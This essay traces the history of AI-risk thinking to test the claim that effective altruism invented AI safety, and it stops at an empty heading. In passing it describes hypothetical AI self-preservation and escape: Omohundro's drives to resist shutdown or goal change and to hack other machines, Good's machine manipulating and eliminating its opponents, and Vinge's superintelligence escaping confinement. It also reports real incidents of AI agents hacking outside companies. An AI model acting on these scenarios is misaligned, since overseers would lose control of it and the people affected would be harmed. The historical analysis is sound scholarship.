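# Did effective altruism invent AI safety?

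## What the claim says and who makes it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many effective altruists work on AI safety, and some people, both admirers and critics, credit or blame the movement for the whole idea that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The claim became a line of attack in American politics in September 2026, when a memo stating that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" began to circulate in the White House.

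Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported that the memo's author was a political adviser to President Trump who does not work for the White House. The memo is therefore not a government document, although some later press accounts treated it as one. The adviser wrote it with Trump in mind and portrayed EA as a fringe, cultish group that puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". (Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed animals, including shrimp.) The memo particularly targets Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The adviser named him among the people who built the EA network, along with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. The adviser put these ties under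 the heading "The Anthropic knot", though both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists.

### The campaign around the memo

By the time the memo appeared, the administration had been attacking EA in public for about a week. The heads of several AI companies had called for slower development after a run of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. On 14 September Trump answered them on social media. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) recounts that he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. The same day he told a conference audience by speakerphone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax".

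The Defense Department then named the movement in a post on X, "Americanism, not effective altruism", which is the best-known line of the campaign. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, paired it with a Fox News interview in which Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the campaign for AI safety, like the movement itself, "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of EA's "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), who writes from the left and also dislikes EA, said in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the Pentagon post started the conflict and that the post was seemingly unprompted. But the post does seem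 to have been prompted, since it came in the same week as Trump's own outburst and shortly after the companies' appeals.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI czar and still advises him, had made a more developed version of the charge almost a year earlier. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he argued in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had counted more than $1 billion in grants from a small circle of EA donors, and he called the grants "propaganda money". As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap is real, but the two countries differ in many ways besides the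 presence of EA donors, and the poll cannot show which of these differences produced it. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors, replied that AI has enormous potential and also poses "some unprecedented risks".

### What the words mean

The closest thing to an official definition of EA comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity founded in Oxford. The philosopher William MacAskill led the drafting. His paper *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) gives the definition as using evidence and reason "to figure out how to benefit others as much as possible", and acting on the result. His own stricter version adds that "the good" means, as a first approximation, everyone's wellbeing counted equally. He also insists that EA is a project and makes no moral demand, so a person can pursue it without believing that anyone has a duty to give up money or time.

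Neither version specifies a cause. Malaria, factory farming and AI are all candidates, and effective altruists disagree about how to rank them. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, conceded in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but said it "would be false to say EA is AI safety".

"AI safety" has a wide and a narrow sense, and people in this debate switch between them. The wide sense covers any serious harm from AI, including biased decisions about loans or jobs, help with fraud, and dangerous medical advice. The narrow sense covers work on how people can keep control of AI systems that may become more capable than humans. The charge against EA concerns the narrow sense.

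An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. Longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority today, gives existential risks great weight because extinction would kill the present generation and prevent all later ones from existing. People can work on AI safety in the narrow sense without being longtermists or expecting doom. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, points out that many members of EA, including some in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone.

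### When effective altruism began

Any claim about who came first depends on when EA began, and journalists have given several dates. In 2025, Roytburg wrote that it was founded a decade earlier. Less than a year later, Nolan and Forlini put the founding almost two decades back. Both dates have some basis, because the organisations existed before the name.

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In 2009 MacAskill and a fellow Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, launched quietly in February 2011.

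By then the Oxford groups wanted to hire staff, so they needed a legal umbrella organization with a name. They also had no good word for the sort of person they were trying to be. In a forum post, *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill recalls that they used the tongue-in-cheek phrase "super-hardcore do-gooder". After brainstorming, the directors voted on a list of fifteen full names, including Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community and High Impact Alliance. Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin. MacAskill expected the name to appear only on legal paperwork and thought the idea was too abstract to catch on.

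In MacAskill's 2019 chapter, seventeen people chose the name on 3 December 2011, but in his forum post the same seventeen voted on 5 December. The later date looks somewhat better supported. MacAskill wrote the post from old emails, and in one of them the organiser asked for suggestions by Sunday evening, with a shortlist to follow. 4 December was a Sunday, so a vote on the 5th fits that schedule better.

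Commenters on the post found earlier uses of the term. The wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology, had a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" from January 2003, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped found a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI in 2000, had written "effective altruist" in 2007. He was pleased to have the mention remembered but thought the credit for coining the term belonged elsewhere.

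AI safety work from before 2007 predates EA by any reasonable dating. Work from 2007 to 2011 is harder to assign, since the first EA organisations existed but nobody yet called them the effective altruism movement.

### Four claims in one

"EA built the AI-doom pipeline" can mean several things, and so can the friendlier statement that EA gave the world AI safety. At least four separate claims are in play:

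1. Origin: effective altruists originated the idea that advanced AI could be catastrophic.
2. Organisation: effective altruists began the organised work on preventing such a catastrophe.
3. Growth: effective altruist money and people made the field of AI safety what it is.
4. Dismissal: the concern is therefore only an effective altruist cause, and everyone else can set it aside.

The claims about origin, organisation and growth are historical, and one can be true while another is false. For example, a movement might pay for most of a field that other people founded, around an idea older than both the movement and the field.

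The dismissal claim would not follow even if the whole history were true. The history would show that the concern came from effective altruists, but not whether the danger is real. A critic needs a further premise, roughly that a concern which effective altruists started or paid for deserves no weight from anyone else. Inferring that a belief is false merely from where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If a drug company had paid for every study of some disease, readers would have good reason to check the studies, but not to conclude that the disease wasn't real.

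A more careful critic could defend a weaker premise, that if people fear AI only because donors paid to frighten them, the number of frightened people is poor evidence of danger. This is probably the best reading of Sacks, who also suggested with his podcast co-hosts in September 2026 that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop". If true, the weaker premise is a reason to discount opinion, but not any arguments or experiments. It also depends on a guess about what people would have believed without the donors' money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, replied to Roytburg that some wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

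### Who says what

Hardly any of the prominent critics state the origin claim outright. Michael came closest when he remarked on what the push for AI safety "comes from", but his remark is more about the motives behind a policy than about where an idea originated.

The boldest version of the organisation claim comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, a friend of the movement. In *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), he listed among EA's achievements that it had "founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it from nothing". He admitted in the same essay to "slightly conflating EA, rationalism, and AI doomerism". Rationalism is the outlook of a neighbouring community that gathered around Yudkowsky's writing. The admission qualifies his claim considerably, because whether EA founded the field may depend on which of those groups the founders belonged to. Nadav Brandes, a genetics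 researcher whom eNCA quoted from an EA conference in October 2026, gave EA similar credit, saying that without its pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously".

Most of the serious statements are about the growth of AI safety, and they vary widely in strength. MacAskill made a modest one in 2019, when he wrote that the EA community had given "significant impetus and support" to technical AI safety as it became a mainstream part of machine learning research. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, made a much stronger one in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), where she wrote that EA was "driving the research agenda in the field of artificial intelligence". Her sentence is about who steers research now, and its truth doesn't depend on who had the idea first, though readers sometimes take it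 to mean that EA invented the danger. She also accused EA of "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety, which is the opposite of the administration's complaint, since Sacks accuses EA of holding the American industry back. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, also makes a claim about EA's influence, describing it as a radical utilitarian movement "that's shaping our perceptions of AI".

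The dismissal claim comes mainly from the administration, though Trump makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. When he told the conference that "the robots will not be taking over", he was denying the danger, and whether he is right depends on evidence about AI. The talk of a conspiracy is an argument from origin, which dismisses the concern because of where it came from. Nolan and Forlini read the attacks on EA as a way to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, and they cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

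Some Trump supporters have also questioned the origins of a group called Humans First. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some Trump allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a front for wealthy interests, because effective altruists had been involved in its beginnings.

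### Why the confusion comes easily

Many people first came across the idea of AI catastrophe in an article about effective altruism. These articles tend to start with Oxford philosophers and malaria nets, move to Silicon Valley, and then describe a surprising turn towards AI. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) presented longtermism as "a growing strain" of the ideology. Scribner's explainer, published four years later, begins with malaria prevention and farm animals and introduces AI safety with "more recently". This order is fair enough as a history of EA, but readers new to the subject will naturally assume that nobody was concerned about AI before EA was.

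Timing helped the claim spread. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, when its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous effective altruist in the world. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month. Millions of people became curious about AI just as newspapers were explaining what EA was and what its donors had been funding.

Some effective altruists tell the story in much the same way. Brandes recalled that he was put off when the movement took up AI as a cause, but later decided he had been "totally wrong". The philosopher Peter Singer, whose argument about rescuing a drowning child helped to inspire EA, defended the movement against the Pentagon in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He praised it for warning about AI "as far back as a decade ago", which suggests to readers that the warnings began around 2016.

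Weiss-Blatt disputes that there was any turn. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* she argues, drawing on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, that EA's leaders cared most about AI from the start and used global poverty to attract recruits. Outsiders saw "mission drift" in 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority and 80,000 Hours ranked AI first among the world's problems. In her view, they were only noticing a priority the leaders already had. The two stories disagree about when effective altruists took up AI and how candid they were about it. But both are histories of EA, and a reader who knows only those has had no reason to ask who else was worried about thinking machines, or when.

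## Warnings about machine intelligence before 2000

Long before anyone called themselves an effective altruist, people worried that machines might outthink and replace humans. Luke Muehlhauser collected many of their warnings in a timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had helped found. The timeline begins with *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), in which the English writer Samuel Butler argued that humans were creating their own successors and should declare "war to the death" on every machine. It is hard to tell how much Butler was joking, but Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, pioneers of computing and automation, took his prediction seriously about ninety years later.

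Turing warned in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from that year, in which Turing considered turning off the power "at strategic moments". Even if that worked, he thought, people would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. These remarks describe the loss of control that AI safety in the narrow sense is about. Turing did not discuss what the machines would do with their control or whether people would survive it, and the only precaution he suggested was turning off the power.

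### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, supplied a mechanism. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the two men had already discussed intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Most of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is about how brains and artificial neural networks might store meaning. The argument that made the paper famous takes up one paragraph near the beginning:

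1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and improvement would feed on itself. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

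The third step doesn't follow from the second as directly as it seems to. By definition, the machine is a better designer than any human, so if it is the best machine humans can design, it should be able to design a better one. For an explosion, each new generation of machines has to do the same. Good considered one way this might not happen, from a science fiction story he had read in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

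A more serious objection is that the improvements may get smaller. Good's premises establish at most that each machine is better than the last, and improvements can continue forever while the total gain stays small. Suppose the second machine is 10 points better than the first on some scale of ability, the third is 5 points better than the second, the next gain is 2.5, and so on. The total gain never reaches 20. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1, and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not fix *r*, which could easily be low if designers find the easy improvements first and each further one takes more research.

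Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who believed in the intelligence explosion, described in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) what would happen if this objection were right. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have some very powerful computers, but the explosion would not happen. Good had only hinted at an answer to the objection. He thought that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost, but he gave no evidence for this.

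A better reply is that the improvements only have to continue until the machines are well past people, even if they stop after that. There is no obvious reason why the limit should lie near the human level. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's later paper on the returns to intelligence, starts from Good's paragraph and ends by calling the subject an open problem. So Good was too confident when he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. He was also wrong about timing, since he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. But the objection mostly affects how fast machines would pull ahead. If they did so slowly, people would have more time to prepare, but would still have to find a way to control them.

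### How worried Good was

Everything hopeful in Good's argument depends on the machine being docile. If it isn't, it may still be the last human invention, but only because people can no longer decide what happens next. The proviso is also slightly circular, because Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it, and they could trust its advice only if it were already well disposed towards them. Barrat complains that writers who quote the paragraph often cut the proviso. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence just before it, which makes the promise seem unconditional.

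Good was largely hopeful in 1965. He opened the paper by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. Another author had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested, half seriously, that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, and mentioned that the human race might become "redundant".

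Good had been blunter several years earlier, in a December 1958 lecture at an IBM laboratory. IBM printed the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good predicted the same explosion and said that it might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He said the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", a problem researchers now call alignment.

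In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good no longer accepted that people could simply switch the machine off. He wrote that it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. People would therefore have to watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians. Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

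Barrat reports another change of mind, in a biographical note that Good wrote in the third person in 1998 for an award from a computing society. In it, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction". He wrote that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat, who got a copy from Good's former assistant, is the only source for it, but it is consistent with what Good had published in 1970.

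Across his writings, Good discussed rapid self-improvement, possible extinction, the weakness of the off switch as a safeguard, and the need to give machines the right aim. He wrote much less about why giving them the right aim might be hard, a question Wiener had taken up in 1960.

### Machines that do what they are told

Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he argued against the popular belief that a machine can never do anything its makers didn't put into it. His evidence was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat its programmer, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

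Wiener worried that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it is too late to turn it off, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. He also worried that machines would carry out instructions literally, like the magic in fairy tales. The sorcerer's apprentice tells a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. Wiener's modern version was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy.

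His most alarming example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Humanity couldn't survive enough real nuclear wars to train it, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring rules differed from the country's actual goals, the machine might win on points while sacrificing "national survival". He concluded that people who use a machine they can't interrupt should first make certain that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

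Good's 1965 paragraph leaves out this part of today's concern. It doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since the bottle factory goes wrong with almost no intelligence. Wiener thought that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better than the machine. He didn't discuss machines designing their own successors or offer a technical remedy, but he asked scientists to use their imagination to work out where new powers might lead.

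Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to build a remedy. Their paper *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Its examples include a robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway, and a software agent that deletes irreplaceable files when told to free up disk space.

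They gave their agent two kinds of instruction to rule out such side effects. The stronger is *dont-disturb(C)*, where C is a condition such as "every file has a backup". A plan satisfies it if every instance of C that is true when the agent starts is still true after each of its actions. The agent may not create new violations, but it doesn't have to repair old ones. The weaker instruction, *restore(C)*, requires only that the agent has put things back by the end of the plan. A direct order can override *restore* but not *dont-disturb*.

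Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks whether the action would break a *dont-disturb* rule. If it is about to delete a paper that has no backup, for example, it can back up the paper first or look for another way to free up space. If there is no safe way, it must refuse the request. This check takes little computation, but Weld and Etzioni had to assume that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that its actions have perfectly predictable effects.

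Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni described their 1994 paper, "The First Law of Robotics," as a "call to arms" and did not claim to have found the right definition of harm. Unlike the earlier warnings, the paper contains a technical proposal that other researchers could test and improve, but its agent is no smarter than its users and has no incentive to get around its rules.

Vinge had argued the year before that rules would not hold a machine much smarter than people. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that the "physical extinction of the human race" was one possible result. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen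 to set them free. Strict built-in rules would also fail, because they would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. For the same reason, he expected laws against such machines only to ensure that somebody else built them first.

Vinge thus discussed human extinction, the failure of confinement and the race between competitors, all prominent in today's debate. He said little about how to give a machine good aims. He hoped instead that people might use computers to raise their own intelligence, though he admitted that some of his suggestions for doing so were a little scary too.

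### Warnings and a research field

These texts refute the claim that effective altruism invented AI safety. Good gave his IBM lecture 53 years before effective altruism had a name, and Vinge spoke to the NASA symposium 14 years before GiveWell existed. A defender of the movement's importance could fairly answer that scattered warnings are not a field, which needs people who work on the same problem for years, read and correct one another, and have jobs or grants that let them continue.

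People who gave early warnings about machine intelligence read only some of one another's work. Turing and Wiener both referred to Butler. Wiener named neither Turing nor Good in his article. Good mentioned a conversation with Wiener in his 1958 lecture, but it was about models of neurons. Weld and Etzioni started from Asimov, and Pynadath and Tambe answered their call to arms seven years later in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001).

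Good's influence on Vinge is much clearer. Vinge quoted the 1965 paragraph at length, including the proviso, and complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". This was unfair to Good's later work. In a 1970 paper, Good had pursued those consequences as far as the execution of the machine's opponents, but Vinge doesn't list that paper among his sources and may never have seen it. Vinge also remembered a moral rule of Good's, to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He couldn't find where Good had published it, and used his bibliography to ask for help.

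The people who later organised work on the problem drew on Good openly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin with his 1965 proposal and describe the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, which is Good's term. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom also quotes Good's paragraph, and suggests that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario. Citations can't prove where Yudkowsky or Bostrom first met the idea. Yudkowsky and colleagues also cite Vinge, and some of them may have come to Good through him, but they presented the idea as Good's.

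There was some continuous discussion by the 1990s. The extropians, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, started a mailing list in 1991. Muehlhauser credits it with many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public. The early messages are private, so outsiders can't check how much of the thinking happened there.

A mailing list is far from a research field. Grants from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research helped pay for Weld and Etzioni's work, so the problem got a little public money. But Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs to 1993, lists no institute, dedicated budget or lasting research programme, and none has come to light for the rest of the decade. He was tracing ideas, so he might have missed an organisation. Good had hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980, but nobody seems to have started his association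 before the century ended.

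## Organised work from 2000 to 2011 and the founding of effective altruism

The first lasting organisation devoted to superhuman AI, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, opened in July 2000, seven years before GiveWell. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists its founders as Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, and Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, but the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international halt to its development.

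### The institute's first aim

Yudkowsky had proposed the institute that January in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). By the Singularity he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wanted to bring it about by building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than people and keep redesigning itself until it overtook them. This was a plan to engineer the intelligence explosion that Good had described. He set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better.

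He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines. He considered it the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and hoped that a superhuman AI could prevent this if it came first: "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He was already trying to prevent extinction, but he saw AI as the remedy. He wanted supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI development, or evade the regulations if they passed.

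The institute's early records fit this account. Timelines gives its first official mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" and dates the wording to 2000. But the wording comes from tax forms, and *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's examination of those forms, has no data for 2000 or 2001, so it may be slightly later. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice from about April 2001, is closer to the founding. It gives the long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI. By then the institute was also starting to promote "Friendly AI" to other AI projects, meaning the design of goals that would make an AI benevolent.

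So the institute was working on friendliness within a year, but as a feature of a machine that Yudkowsky still meant to build soon. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* recounts his forecast from 2000 that the job would take five to twenty years, and probably eight to ten. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long treatment of the problem. The next month the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for building the AI.

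The bigger change came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled looking back at his 1997 proposals and realising what they would have done. He had believed that if humanity survived long enough, the Singularity would happen and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Now he saw that a project could follow all the rules of science, with good intentions, and still kill everyone. He decided that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet." He wrote this account six years later, but it is consistent with the institute cancelling Flare in 2003.

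Both he and the institute still intended to build a friendly AI eventually. In 2008 the institute gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI led by the institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel. In 2010 the institute changed its official mission from developing a safe general AI to developing "the theory and particulars" of one. A strict historian could therefore date the institute's safety work from 2001, when it took up friendliness, or from 2003, when it stopped trying to build the AI first. Both dates are before any EA organisation existed.

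### Who paid for it

The institute was tiny for several years. From 2002 to 2004 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants, and it ended 2004 with about $32,000. It appointed an executive director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004, and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, matched $100,000 of donations over the winter of 2005–06. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a conference on AI and the future, at Stanford. *SIAI* lists large gifts in 2007 from Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000).

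By February 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year, according to interview notes by Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of GiveWell. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 and Anna Salamon, a researcher, earned $36,000. Visiting fellows received room and board, and a few also received $1,500 a month.

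GiveWell had considered the institute and declined to recommend it. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that there were "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Some readers replied that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would be worth more than any ordinary charity. Karnofsky called this "Pascal's Mugging", an argument in which someone asks for money by describing an enormous payoff whose probability nobody can estimate.

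Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student who had co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can that year, pressed Karnofsky in the comments. He argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, counting only people already alive. A donation with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that would still save seven lives on average. One vote in a swing state has roughly the same chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people think voters are falling for a Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky answered that he didn't object to small probabilities in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. But he couldn't comfortably set any minimum, however small, for the institute's chance of success. Beckstead thought people could set a rough minimum even for murky risks, and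 the two never settled the point.

In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but was "a pretty long way from sold" on their team and approach. He expanded on his doubts in a widely read critique in 2012. So an EA founder publicly took the risk seriously before the movement had a name, but GiveWell, its best-known charity evaluator, did nothing to finance the work. Thiel had begun supporting the institute before GiveWell existed.

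### Bostrom's papers and the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the subject an academic form and is the source of the definition of existential risk that most people in the field use. He argued that people handle most dangers by trial and error, which can't work for a danger that leaves nobody to learn from the error. AI was one of the dangers he listed, along with nuclear war, engineered diseases and the misuse of nanotechnology. In his example of the danger from AI, someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

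The paperclip story comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence whose highest goal is making paperclips, and which converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He argued that a highly intelligent machine won't necessarily have humane motives, so its designers have to supply them at the start. A machine whose goal is to be friendly will try to keep that goal, and by the same reasoning, one whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to let anyone improve its goals.

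Bostrom also made a case for haste in the 2003 paper, which is odd for one of the founding papers of AI safety. He thought a superintelligence could help humanity survive nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to get through both dangers, but if superintelligence came first and went well, they might face only one. This is a more guarded version of Yudkowsky's argument from 2000.

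In another paper from 2003, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated how long a delay would be justified for the sake of safety. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that future, which is as much as we would gain by raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point. Any delay that people could realistically cause is far shorter than 10 million years, so by this calculation even a small gain in safety would justify it. The calculation assumes that lives in the distant future count as much as present ones and that it is better for more of them to exist, which many philosophers dispute. *History of effective altruism* credits the paper with influencing longtermism and the many effective altruists who work on existential risk.

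Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (Timelines, *Timeline of effective altruism*). It offered academic posts and Oxford's prestige to people studying subjects that most of their colleagues thought eccentric. Bostrom and the physicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which included Yudkowsky's work on AI alongside chapters on asteroids and pandemics. The founders of Giving What We Can were also in Oxford, and the institute employed one of them.

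### What computer scientists thought

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had spoken at the Singularity Institute's 2007 summit but did not work there, made a more general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would win fewer games if somebody switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to acquire some, by breaking into other people's machines if necessary.

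None of this requires the robot to be hostile, and the same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and thought they would appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. Wiener had shown how a machine could do harm by following a bad instruction, and Omohundro explained why it might then resist correction. His argument applies only to systems that pursue their goals consistently and can plan well enough to see what would help achieve them. Nobody had built a system with that much foresight in 2008.

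The most eminent group to look at the question in these years was unconvinced. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. After several months of emails and calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni, co-author of the 1994 "call to arms", but nobody from the Singularity Institute.

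*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group that studied these questions wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Yet some panelists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and find out how likely one was, which suggests that the reassurance was premature. The interim report doesn't explain the scepticism, though it mentions that AI researchers were themselves somewhat disappointed by the field's progress. The panelists agreed that studying how to verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, which is safety research by most definitions.

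Bart Selman, the other chair, later recalled in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He wrote that five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. Admirers of EA are therefore right that academic computer scientists had largely left the problem to outsiders. But in 2008 those outsiders were mostly the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's group, and no EA organisation had founded either.

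### Shared founders and forums

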